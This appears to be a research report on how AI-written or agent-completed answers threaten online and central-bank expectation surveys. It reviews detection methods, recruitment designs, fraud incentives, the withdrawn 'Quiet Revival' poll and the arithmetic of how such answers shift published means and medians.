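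Those agents ran on their makers' default settings. In the survey by Rilla and colleagues, which gave each agent a persona to maintain, six of the nine configurations never reported using AI. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 human respondents on Prolific admitted to using it either, though typing records raised suspicion about 8% of one group. The question is easy to ask and catches some agents, but a "no" is weak evidence that a respondent didn't use AI.

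### What respondents write

Text detectors estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a passage. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four of them in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, and it largely held up on passages under 50 words, where the others became less reliable. But 50 words is long for a survey answer. When Xu and Malkin asked people how drone operators should handle their data, the typical human answer was 12 words long and the typical suspected AI answer was 31.

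Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors using answers from three surveys run before 2020, when respondents had no chatbots to use. They had models produce matching answers in three ways: by polishing a person's own answer, by writing one from the question alone, and by imitating a particular respondent through the whole survey. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On answers written from the question alone, the best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93. On polished answers the range was 0.55 to 0.74, and on the imitations most scores were close to 0.5.

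Rilla and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, that written answers separate agents from people better than timing, clicks or ratings do. They converted each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and measured the distance between the average agent and the average person as

D = √( Σ (h − a)² / v ),

where h and a are the human and agent averages for one of those numbers, v is its variance, and the sum runs over all 1,024. The median distance was 21.1 for the free models and 16.0 for the fully commercial agents. But a rating from 0 to 10 goes into the same formula with one term in the sum instead of 1,024, so text has a big head start. Dividing by √1,024, which is 32, gives a typical gap of 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations per number, and nobody would think that remarkable on a single rating. Text probably does contain more to go on, because many modest differences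 add up. Still, a large gap between two averages doesn't mean that anyone could sort the individual answers correctly, and sorting them is the task that Wang and colleagues set.

Looking at all of a respondent's answers together improved detection. Agents wrote answers of more even length than people do and filled in more of the optional boxes. A simple score built from four such signs, which needs only five respondents known to be human for comparison, raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75, but it still missed most agents. With the threshold set so that 5% of genuine people fail, the score caught 28% of agents, against 12% for the best existing detector. At a threshold that fails 1% of people, it caught 15.5%.

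Reading the answers still works surprisingly well, at least on respondents who make no effort to hide their use of AI. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist (Alan Turing came up six times), compared with one of the other 153, who tended to pick relatives, friends and performers. Asked for the shape of a red ball, most of the suspects described a sphere, while most of the others said "round" or "circle". In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) study a more systematic version, which compares respondents' answers with AI answers generated in advance. Xu and Malkin point out that this method depends on knowing how respondents word their prompts.

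### Typing, pasting and the browser

Copy-and-paste records were the most reliable sign of AI use in Xu and Malkin's main study, which surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The survey page logged typing, mouse activity, pasted text and switches to other browser tabs. The researchers suspected anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage of ten words or more from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every written question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. These rules flagged 8% of respondents to the standard survey on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They also flagged everyone the researchers had suspected after checking the records by hand. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so this shows only that the rules agreed with the researchers' own judgement.

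The other records were less useful for detecting AI. Suspected AI users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else, and a rule that counted tab switches produced many false alarms and many misses. Suspected AI users seem to have taken longer to finish the survey, with a median of ten minutes against six, although that difference could be due to chance. Removing people who rush, a standard way to clean survey data, would not have caught them. When the researchers blocked copy and paste altogether on Mechanical Turk, 29% of respondents gave poor written answers, such as a bare "yes" or something irrelevant.

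Prolific offers researchers a check of this kind for written answers. It tracks more than fifteen behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs, and ignores the words themselves. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* reports a precision of 98.7% in the company's own tests, meaning that AI had produced 98.7% of the answers the check flagged. It also reports a false positive rate of 0.6%, meaning that the check wrongly flagged 6 in every 1,000 genuine answers. A Prolific help page for participants calls the 98.7% "accuracy", which is a different quantity. A separate Prolific check looks for automated behaviour on any type of question. Gordon reports that it made no errors in the test with 125 people and 125 agent runs. Both sets of figures are Prolific's results for its own product.

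Security services that many websites already use can also provide evidence that a respondent is an AI. Google's reCAPTCHA scores how human each visit looks from behaviour on the page and the visitor's history, while Cloudflare screens visitors by internet address and browser characteristics. Cloudflare stopped none of the nine agent configurations that Rilla and colleagues tested, but they had to leave out another agent because Cloudflare blocked it. reCAPTCHA caught two of the configurations in every run, four in only some runs, and three in none. In Prolific's test it caught 96% of agents, but Prolific used a far stricter cut-off, and 7% of human participants failed too.

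In the same test, mouse tracking caught 94% of the agents, because they moved the cursor less and more directly than people did, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the people. It would not help detect people who copy answers from a chatbot, because they still move the mouse themselves.

No single check reliably caught all nine configurations, and Rilla and colleagues recommend using several at once, as does WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. The test supports this more strongly than the paper's cautious wording suggests, since one hidden instruction, the paste log and reCAPTCHA would together have caught all 360 runs. But nobody could have known beforehand which three checks to pick, and the researchers did not try to tune the agents to evade them. The published failure rates cover only the agents, so it is unclear how many of the 3,242 people these checks would have excluded.

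### How often a flag is right

The share of flagged answers that AI wrote depends on the check and on how common AI answers are. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common they are. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to their survey records. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of 712,930 submissions, although 68% of the members had used it on a survey at least once. The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because most of these members also used other AI services, or lower, because the sample contains only regular ChatGPT users.

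Take 10,000 answers, of which AI wrote 1%, or 100. Suppose a check catches 90% of AI answers and has Prolific's false positive rate of 0.6%. It flags 90 of the 100 AI answers. It also flags 0.6% of the 9,900 human answers, which is about 59. So 90 of its 149 flags are right:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.006) ≈ 0.60.

How often a check for AI-written answers is right when it flags someone depends on how common those answers are. If AI wrote 10% of the answers, 94% of one such check's flags would be right. If AI wrote about 1%, four in ten of the people flagged would have written their own answers, and if it wrote 0.1%, only 13% of the flags would be right.

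This is also why Prolific's 98.7% precision can't carry over to an ordinary survey. Precision depends on the share of answers written by AI. If the 98.7% and the 0.6% come from the same test, that share must have been at least 31%, even if the check caught every AI answer. That is reasonable for testing a detector, but far higher than the share Prolific's customers normally receive.

Gordon's figures for whole-survey agents allow the same calculation for each method. The last column below assumes that 1% of respondents are agents.

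| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check for agents | 100% | 0% | 30–100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Pairs of questions that should agree | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Questions a person should answer "don't know" | 47% | 31% | 2% |

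The first row gives a range because the test was small, and the false positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, only 30% of the flags would be correct. The people in the test also had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, so ordinary members of the public would probably fail more of these checks. But researchers may want to remove people who fail attention checks anyway.

Using more checks can remove more genuine respondents, depending on what counts as failing. If each of eighteen checks had a false positive rate of 0.6% and their errors were unrelated, a survey body that removed everyone who failed any check would lose about 10% of its genuine respondents.

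Repeated evidence on the same person is more useful. The New York Fed's SCE follows people for up to twelve months. Suppose a check had the same error rates on its questionnaire, and 1% of the panel used AI every month. Over a year, a genuine member would have a 7% chance of at least one false flag but only a 0.2% chance of two or more. About 82% of members with at least two flags would be AI users, as would over 99% of those with at least three. This calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, which they probably don't. For example, someone who always drafts answers in a word processor will set off a paste check every month.

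Sehgal and colleagues also found that the 5% of members with the most AI-assisted submissions accounted for 64% of the total. Excluding those 21 people cut the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. The researchers recommend vetting members on evidence from many surveys. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* describes how the company also looks beyond individual forms, using a probability sample as a benchmark to help detect bad data in an opt-in sample.

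### Removing the wrong people

False flags can bias a survey if the people wrongly flagged differ from everyone else, and they probably do. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Litman, who investigated suspicious accounts on Mechanical Turk and found that what looked like bots were people abroad with little English. Those people didn't belong in an American survey, but an immigrant household in Texas, which does belong in one, might write in much the same way. Xu and Malkin cite work by Weixin Liang and others showing that AI-text detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language. The survey industry has known about the risk for some time. Sepulvado's *Detecting LLM-Generated Survey Responses* presented a NORC detector to US federal statisticians and listed a formal assessment of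 bias among the next steps.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people expect inflation of 3% and 200 expect 5%, so the average is 3.4%. Ten AI answers of 2% lower it to 3.39%. The survey body then runs a check that removes all ten, but also removes 10% of the people who expect 3% and half of those who expect 5%, perhaps because more people in the second group struggle with the form. In total, the check wrongly removes 18% of people, which is fewer than Prolific's visual illusions would. The average is now 3.24%, so the check has moved it more than ten times as far as the AI answers did. Weighting the sample afterwards by age or education would correct some of this error, but only to the extent that those traits explain who failed the check.

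In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found that one way of screening respondents in a real opt-in survey increased error because it removed valid cases.

The danger is much smaller at a false positive rate of 0.6%. The check would wrongly remove six people in 1,000, and even if all six expected 5%, the average would fall by only 0.01 points. The harm could still build up in a panel that expels people after one flag, and it would be greater for groups whose answers get extra weight, such as the SCE gives to people with little schooling.

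Prolific tells its members in *What are authenticity checks* that a flag is "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision". Researchers seem very lenient in that review. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI. The rate for unassisted submissions was about the same.

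### Forms made of numbers and tick-boxes

Expectation surveys consist mostly of numbers and tick-boxes, so several of these checks have little to analyze. A person who gets the figure 3% from a chatbot and types "3" leaves the same record as someone who reached that figure alone. Prolific's check for chatbot use works only on free-text questions, according to the company's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study*. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the written questions from their surveys, the score of their combined measure fell from 0.75 to 0.655.

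People also use AI on questions that don't ask for written answers. In the Prolific records, 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and in 40% of them the person had sent ChatGPT just one message. Help of that kind with a monthly inflation survey would be almost impossible to detect. Checks for agents that complete whole surveys have an advantage, because hidden traps, mouse tracking and browser signals don't depend on text.

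Unusually consistent numerical answers might be a sign of AI. In the SCE, some people give a single inflation forecast that falls in the tails of their own probability curve, and a model would probably be more consistent. However, a rule that flagged consistent answers would remove the most careful respondents first, and a rule that flagged inconsistent answers would mostly remove people. In Prolific's test, 85% of people answered the paired questions consistently, while the rate for AI agents ranged from 27% to 91%.

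Rilla and colleagues advise researchers to keep written questions in their surveys because the answers can reveal AI use. A central bank could, for instance, ask people why they expect prices to rise as much as they do. But people who use AI on surveys say they do it mostly because they have trouble putting their thoughts into words, so they would be most likely to use AI on that question. Xu and Malkin say that survey bodies that record how people type should tell respondents, and they warn that the recording can raise privacy concerns. A household already unsure about a letter from an unfamiliar survey may well decide not to reply if it learns that its typing will be recorded.

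## Recruiting and verifying the people who answer

A survey body can learn almost nothing about a respondent from a typed answer like "3", but it has much more control over who receives the survey. Careful recruitment can make fake respondents unprofitable, and in some designs nearly impossible.

### What cheating pays

In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (May 2026), Courtney Kennedy, then head of survey methods at the US-based Pew Research Center, compares what a cheat could earn by using AI on opt-in panels and on Pew's own panel, which recruits by post. Someone running five AI accounts on opt-in panels would make $30,000 a month if each account took 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey. Pew pays more per survey, $11 on average, but it sends each member fewer than two a month and allows only one account per person, so a member who left everything to an AI would make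 $22 a month.

The $30,000 is probably too high. At ten minutes each, 200 surveys would take 33 hours, so any panel company that tracked its members' time would notice. An account could instead take seven surveys a day, and 40% of Zhang, Xu and Alvero's Prolific respondents had taken at least that many in the previous 24 hours. After paying for the AI, which Westwood estimates at five cents a survey, each account would clear about $200 a month. The cheat would then need 150 accounts to make $30,000.

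Fraud on this scale therefore depends on having many accounts. A panel company can make it harder by limiting how many surveys each member may take, as the survey vendor Verasight recommends in *A simple but crucial strategy for keeping bots and AI fraud out* (2026). With a limit of four a month, the same income would require nearly 8,000 accounts. The limit is useless, though, if the company can't tell that one person owns them all, which is hard to detect when recruitment is open and online. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a study in which bots generated over 95% of the responses recruited through Twitter.

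Inviting households at random by post avoids the problem, because nobody can open an account without a letter. Michigan aims for 125 interviews a week with newly invited households and assumes that 3% of them will respond, according to Dominic Ricottone's wiki. That takes about 4,200 letters a week, in a country of roughly 130 million households. A fraudster who controlled 100 postal addresses would wait about six years, on average, for one letter, and could use it for two interviews at most, because Michigan invites people back only once.

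### An invited person with a chatbot

An invited person can still hand the form to an AI. Michigan can use the PIN to tie each reply to a letter, but it can't tell who or what chose the answers. Kennedy concedes that members of Pew's panel could use an AI too, but replies that scale is what matters, since no member can do it hundreds of times a day.

That is a good reply about professional fraud, but it is less convincing when thousands of people separately start using chatbots to answer surveys for convenience. Limiting people to one account caps the damage that any one cheat can do, but not the number of cheats. If many of them ask the same chatbot the same question, their answers will also resemble one another, much as if one person had sent them all.

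Low response rates add to the risk. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members whom Pew invited to a survey completed it, a response rate of 86%. But the cumulative rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left, was 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). If one in a thousand of the other 97% took part because a browser agent could do the work, they would make up about 3% of the replies. If one in a hundred did, they would make up about a quarter.

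A surge of this kind should raise response rates, but no survey body has reported one. Pew Research Center's cumulative response rate was also 3% in February, according to its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). This is only weak reassurance, because many panel members probably joined before capable browser agents existed.

The temptation may also grow with time on a panel. Michigan interviews people up to twice, the New York Fed up to twelve times and the ECB up to 24 times. Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, studied more than 950,000 replies to the ECB's survey. Other things being equal, people in their twelfth round expected inflation to be about two percentage points lower than they had in their first. Better forecasting explained only about half of the fall. Long-standing members were also more likely to say prices would stay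 the same, and they spread their probabilities over fewer ranges, which may mean they were making less effort.

They also rounded less and reported more certainty. Someone who started copying answers from a chatbot would probably change in much the same way, so the ECB would struggle to distinguish automated respondents from tired or better-informed ones by their answers.

### Cleaning an opt-in sample afterwards

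Opt-in surveys can't choose their applicants as carefully, so they have to screen them. Pew tested three screening methods using a survey of 11,114 adults in November 2024, just after the US presidential election, and Mercer published the results in August 2026. The respondents came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, an exchange that pools survey-takers from many suppliers. Pew let everyone finish, then worked out whom each method would have removed.

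The first method used trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly "no". Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. In all, 18% answered "yes" to at least one of these questions.

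The second method was Sentry, an automated system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. Sentry asks a few short questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device, location and browser. It would have turned away 48% of the sample. Seven in ten of those respondents had given a poor written answer, while only 7% had failed a check for fraudulent behaviour.

For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and home address and looked for them in a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and Pew found 73% of those in the file, so matching would have removed the other 64% of the sample.

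Pew could not know who was genuine, so it compared signs of careless answering before and after applying each method. These signs included the share of people who said "yes" to at least ten of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things, and the share of written answers that made no sense or came from an AI. Pew also reversed the order of the answer options for half the sample. Careful readers should choose the same answers either way, so the average gap between the two halves measures how many people clicked near the top of the list.

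| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problem answers to a written question | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Trap questions did about as well as Sentry while removing far fewer people. Matching made two of the measures worse, mostly because respondents were asked for a name and address. Among those who refused, 3% had said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching therefore removed careful respondents who wanted to protect their privacy. Looking people up in the voter file didn't solve this problem, because a fair number of bogus respondents gave details that matched a real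 voter, possibly someone else.

In the last row of the table, screening made the estimate less accurate. Trump won by about two points, so the unscreened tie was closer to the truth than any of the screened results. Mercer found that the most careless respondents favoured Trump by about 30 points. Pew had seen similar respondents favour Biden heavily when it asked about the 2020 election, so many of them were probably naming the winner. Their answers had hidden the genuine respondents' lean towards Harris. Pew discovered this because it knew the election result, but an expectation survey has no such figure to check against in the month it publishes.

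Trap questions also flagged people who described themselves as Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and Sentry flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer warns against concluding that Hispanic people are bad at surveys. Bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic or young, perhaps because they hope to qualify for more surveys that seek people in those groups.

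The study is already out of date as evidence about AI. Pew classed 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, all in an easily spotted style, so the study tested defences against lazy humans. Both of the methods that worked relied on the cheats being careless. A current model playing an ordinary adult would be unlikely to claim that it had been to the space station, and it would write a sensible paragraph for Sentry.

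### The revival that wasn't

Fraudsters tend to pose as members of sought-after groups, which helps explain one of the more embarrassing polling failures of recent years. In 2024 the British polling company YouGov surveyed 13,146 adults through its opt-in panel for the Bible Society, a Christian charity. Some 12% said they went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, attendance had apparently risen from 4% to 16%, according to Premier Christianity. The society published the findings in 2025 as *The Quiet Revival*, which prompted a national discussion about young people returning to religion.

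Others doubted the Bible Society's "Quiet Revival" report. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which picks its sample at random, monthly attendance among Christians under 35 was 26%, down from an average of 36% in the three years before the pandemic, according to NatCen, which runs the survey. The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026. Its chief executive, Williams (2026), wrote in *Bible Society withdraws its "Quiet Revival" report* that the society had repeatedly sought and received assurances from YouGov over 15 months, and that YouGov had then said it had failed to activate key quality control technology.

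YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* puts this more gently, describing some anti-fraud measures as "not administered in the optimal way". The company accepted full responsibility. It found that fraudulent respondents were concentrated in the groups the survey emphasised, enough to shift the main result by a few points. YouGov had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get enough young people from minorities. Few genuine panel members fit such a quota, and fraudsters claim to fit it because they expect more surveys and rewards.

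If true attendance had stayed at 8% and every fake respondent claimed to be a regular churchgoer, fakes would have needed to make up only a little over 4% of the sample to produce the 12% figure. YouGov blamed fraudulent respondents and did not mention AI, so the case is evidence of weak recruitment and screening, whatever tools the fraudsters used.

The Bible Society held back the report for three months while its researchers looked into weighting, sampling error and other possible faults, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*. But it could not inspect YouGov's fraud detection systems and had to trust the company that they worked. Any organisation that hires an outside panel, including a central bank, is in roughly this position. YouGov says that fewer than 1% of its UK panel members now fail its tests, and it has promised to repeat the survey. *AI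 is Passing Your Quality Checks* (2026), from another survey vendor, puts Focaldata's own removal rate at 35% to 40% and the industry average at around 10%. Focaldata has an interest in making its rivals look lax, and a buyer has little way to check any of these numbers.

### Company executives, real and pretended

Finance chiefs are much rarer than young churchgoers, and surveys of them pay more. Suppose an opt-in panel has 100,000 members, of whom 100 are finance chiefs. A well-paid survey for finance chiefs attracts all of them, plus 400 other members who falsely claim the job to get in. Only 0.4% of the panel has lied, but four in five respondents are impostors. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found impostor shares as high as 80% in paid online surveys of specialised groups. With AI, impostors can give plausible answers about cash flow without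 knowing anything about it.

Yotzov and colleagues avoided the problem by working with central banks. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they used existing surveys to ask senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. For the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, staff find suitable executives in public and commercial sources, then phone them to confirm their job and company before letting them join. A team at the University of Nottingham does the same for the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, draws its firms from the official business register and gets 8,000 to 9,000 replies a quarter.

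The American and British panels do not pay respondents. This removes the financial motive for pretending to be an executive, but it also means that people need another reason to answer. Yotzov and colleagues think respondents take part to share their views, receive the results and stay on good terms with the central bank. Few commercial survey companies could offer a relationship with a central bank.

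Business surveys can also be checked against outside records. When researchers matched the Decision Maker Panel with the accounts that British companies file, the firms' survey answers on employment and sales agreed closely with those accounts. Such matching would soon expose an impostor who invented figures for a named company, but it would not catch someone who reported last year's sales correctly and let a model guess next year's, at least until the following year's accounts came in.

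Even when a survey has verified an executive's identity, a colleague or an AI tool may fill in the form. More than two-thirds of the executives in the study use AI in a typical working week. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey starts from a sample of real firms, so invented companies can't get in, but at some firms the form may well go to whoever handles paperwork. The survey's response rate is around 10%, so the same arithmetic applies as for Pew's panel. If one in a hundred of the firms that now ignore the form let an agent answer it, those firms would supply about 8% of the replies.

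### How exposed each survey is

The ratings below are judgements based on each survey's published design. Fake accounts are a risk where people can sign themselves up. Real respondents are more likely to have an AI fill in the form when the questionnaire is long or when they are surveyed many times.

| Survey | Documented way in | Times each person answers | Risk of fake accounts | Risk of real people handing over the form |
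|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Letter to a random address | Up to 2 | Low | Moderate |
| New York Fed | Random addresses in the 2017 design | Up to 12, for $15 each | Unclear | Fairly high |
| Conference Board | Toluna's opt-in panel | Not documented | High | Moderate |
| ECB | Random phone calls for a third, online recruitment for the rest | Up to 24 | Low for a third, fairly high for the rest | Fairly high |
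| Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel | Phone call to a named executive | Monthly, unpaid | Very low | Moderate |
| Census Bureau | Sample of firms | Every 12 weeks | Very low | Moderate |

The ECB's survey is more exposed to fake respondents than its official status might suggest. Ipsos recruits 6,000 of the target 19,000 respondents by dialling random phone numbers, according to the ECB's survey guide (2024). Most of the other 13,000 come from existing online panels, and the rest are newly recruited, a few of them through social media advertising. Seven of the eleven countries have no randomly recruited respondents. If an existing panel contains fake accounts, some of them can enter the ECB's panel through the invitation. However, the ECB's panel offers only one 20-minute survey and one shorter one a month, so a professional fraudster would earn little from it.

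The same design gives the ECB a test that few other survey bodies have. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, it surveys about 1,500 people from each source every month. If AI accounts were multiplying in the online panels, the two groups' answers would probably drift apart, and the ECB could see this within months. People who copy their answers from a chatbot would be in both groups, so the comparison would not detect them.

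The New York Fed's survey is harder to rate because the only published account of its recruitment still describes the Conference Board's old mail survey. If the bank still invites people who answer the Conference Board's survey, its sample now begins with an opt-in panel. If it has found another source, the risk could be as low as Michigan's. Either way, $180 for a year of monthly surveys would attract few professional fraudsters. The bank could resolve this by publishing a short paragraph on where its respondents come from.

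Money is a stronger motive for fraud in the Conference Board's index, because a Toluna account can also be used for other surveys. A fraudster could answer the Conference Board's survey for the money without knowing or caring that it feeds a widely watched economic indicator.

None of these four household survey bodies appears to have published a policy on AI answers. Hsu's announcement of Michigan's move to the web covered the effects of losing the interviewer and of laying out questions on a screen, but not AI. The New York Fed's and ECB's FAQs don't mention it either. The Conference Board's technical note on its switch to Toluna dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. These bodies may still check for AI answers, since survey companies often keep their checks secret to avoid helping cheats. But publishing a count of suspicious replies would reveal little about the checks, and without one,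 people who rely on the figures have to guess how common such replies are.

### The price of knowing who answers

Random recruitment is expensive. At a 3% response rate, Michigan needs about 33 letters for each interview with a new household. It needs only about two invitations per interview with households that have already taken part once, because it assumes that 48% of them will respond again. Pew's margin of error of 1.8 points in June 2026 accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the 97% who never answered hold different views from the 3% who did.

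Recruiting a random sample by mail is also slower at the start. Pew collected 11,114 opt-in interviews in six days, whereas a new random sample has to wait for a letter and usually a reminder. The difference shrinks once a panel has been recruited, and Pew's own panel returned its 3,488 interviews in a week. A central bank that wants to know how households have reacted to a sudden jump in petrol prices is therefore better off with a standing panel than with fresh addresses, even though standing members have had more time to tire of the questions.

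Stricter identity checks would also drive away some respondents. Focaldata recommends checks based on devices or on biometrics, such as a face scan. Half of Pew's opt-in respondents wouldn't give even a name and address, and those who refused were the better respondents. People who distrust institutions would probably be among the first to refuse a face scan from a central bank, and their views on inflation may well differ from everyone else's. A survey that starts from a postal address needs fewer of these checks because the researchers already know where the respondent lives.

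Phoning a few respondents back might be a gentler check. People who had just filled in the web form and left a number would be much easier to reach than the strangers Michigan used to dial. Each month, staff could ask 50 of them some of the same questions again. People tend to sound more cheerful on the phone than on a web form, but Hsu found that such differences stayed fairly stable while Michigan ran both kinds of survey. If the gap began to widen, there would be reason to suspect that something other than the respondent was filling in the form.

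## What AI answers do to the published figures

Some AI answers will get through whatever a survey body does, and their effect on the published figures is mostly arithmetic. Call e the share of answers that come from AI, and let people give the rest. If the human answers average H and the AI answers average A, the published mean is

(1 − e) × H + e × A,

so the bias is e × (A − H), the AI share times the gap between the two averages. As an illustration, if households expect 5% inflation on average and every AI answer is 3%, a 5% AI share lowers the mean by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. The share has to be a weighted one. In the SCE, respondents with little schooling count about three times each, so 20 AI answers among 1,000 could carry 6% of the weight instead of 2%.

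An AI agent with a made-up identity adds a response that shouldn't exist, so its answer should be compared with the average household's. When a real panel member copies a chatbot's figure, the right comparison is with what that person would have said. The gap may well be smaller in the second case. In the ECB's September 2025 results, younger and higher-income people expected somewhat lower inflation than everyone else, and graduates are more likely to admit using AI on surveys. If the people who copy chatbot answers would have said 3.5% on average and the chatbot says 3%, a 5% share of such answers lowers the mean by only 0.025 percentage points.

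Few surveys make it possible to see how AI answers shift an average. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports one that does. The researchers gave respondents on seven online platforms five tests that people in a supervised room almost never failed. The share failing at least one ran from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample drawn from Mechanical Turk, against 2.4% in the room. The survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The Mechanical Turk sample gave an average rating of 2.33, which fell to 1.22 once the researchers dropped everyone who had failed a test. This implies that the dropped respondents averaged about 3.9, though some of them were probably people who often paste text. The gap would probably be smaller on a question about prices, because AI users and other respondents are especially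 likely to disagree about the ethics of using AI.

Nobody has a figure for e in an official survey. The failure rates Zhang and colleagues reported are much higher than the counts in Retraction Watch's account of the Prolific study, where 12 of 13 suppliers were under 1%. The illustrations that follow mostly use 5%, a round number between those findings.

### Means and medians

The median resists a single absurd answer, but a cluster of plausible ones is another matter. Suppose every AI answer lies above the published median. Half of all answers lie below it, and those are all human. People make up only 1 − e of the sample, so that half of the sample amounts to a fraction

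0.5 / (1 − e)

of the people. With e at 5% this is 0.526, so the published median is really the households' 53rd percentile. If every AI answer lies below the median, the same argument run from the other end gives the 47th.

How many percentage points that comes to depends on how closely households' expectations cluster around the median. The distribution below is an illustration, and only its median, 3.9%, comes from a real survey, the SCE for September 2026. The 12% who expect falling prices is a guess based on *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that before the pandemic about 10% of households expected deflation a year ahead, and that the share has risen well above this since late 2023.

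| Expected inflation (illustration) | Share of households | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 0–2% | 13% | 25% |
| 2–3% | 16% | 41% |
| 3–4% | 10% | 51% |
| 4–5% | 9% | 60% |
| 5–7% | 15% | 75% |
| Above 7% | 25% | 100% |

Suppose households' answers are evenly spread within each band and a long upper tail brings their mean to 5%. If 5% of the sample is AI and every AI respondent answers 3%, the published median is 3.64%, the value that 47.4% of households' answers fall below. If the AI respondents all answer 8%, the median is 4.18%.

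| AI share (illustration) | Mean, AI answers all 3% | Median, AI answers all 3% | Median, AI answers all 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 1% | 4.98 | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| 5% | 4.90 | 3.64 | 4.18 |
| 10% | 4.80 | 3.34 | 4.51 |
| 20% | 4.60 | 3.00 | 5.33 |

The median moves more than the mean here, although it is usually considered the more stable of the two. For small AI shares, the median shifts by roughly half the AI share divided by the density of households near the median. In the illustration, 10% of households fall in the one-point range around 3.9%, so a 5% AI share shifts the median by 2.5 ÷ 10, or about a quarter of a point. If households' answers were clustered twice as closely, the shift would be half as big.

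The SCE's one-year median rose by 0.3 points in September 2026, which Reuters reported as a jump, and it stayed at 3.9% in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026). A 5% share of chatbot answers at 3%, new that September, would have lowered the median by about a quarter of a point and hidden nearly all of the rise. A shift of that size would be hard to notice in the Michigan survey, whose median varies more from month to month. It went from 4.0% in January 2026 to 3.4, 3.8, 4.7 and 4.8 in the following months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *University of Michigan: Inflation Expectation*. With 1,200 respondents and the illustrative distribution, the median has a standard error of about 0.14 points from sampling alone. A 1% AI share would shift the median by about a third of that standard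 error, and a 5% share by nearly twice the standard error.

In the bottom row of the table, the median reaches 3.0 once AI answers of 3% make up about 15% of the sample, and it stays there as their share grows. When they make up 20%, the median is 3.0 as long as between 37.5% and 62.5% of households expect less than 3%, so opinion could shift a great deal without changing the headline figure. The New York Fed's interpolation of tied answers would let the figure move only slightly.

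The first formula applies to questions that ask for a chance from 0 to 100, because their answers are averaged into plain means. The mean chance that people gave themselves of losing their job fell by 0.2 points to 13.8% in November 2025, according to the New York Fed's *Inflation Expectations Steady; Consumers Expect Worsening Financial Situations and Rising Medical Costs* (2025). If 5% of the answers had come from a model that always answered 5%, the mean would have been 0.44 points lower, a difference more than twice the reported change. Winsorising, which the ECB applies to its means, would not correct this, since a model's answers are rarely extreme.

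### When expectations look settled

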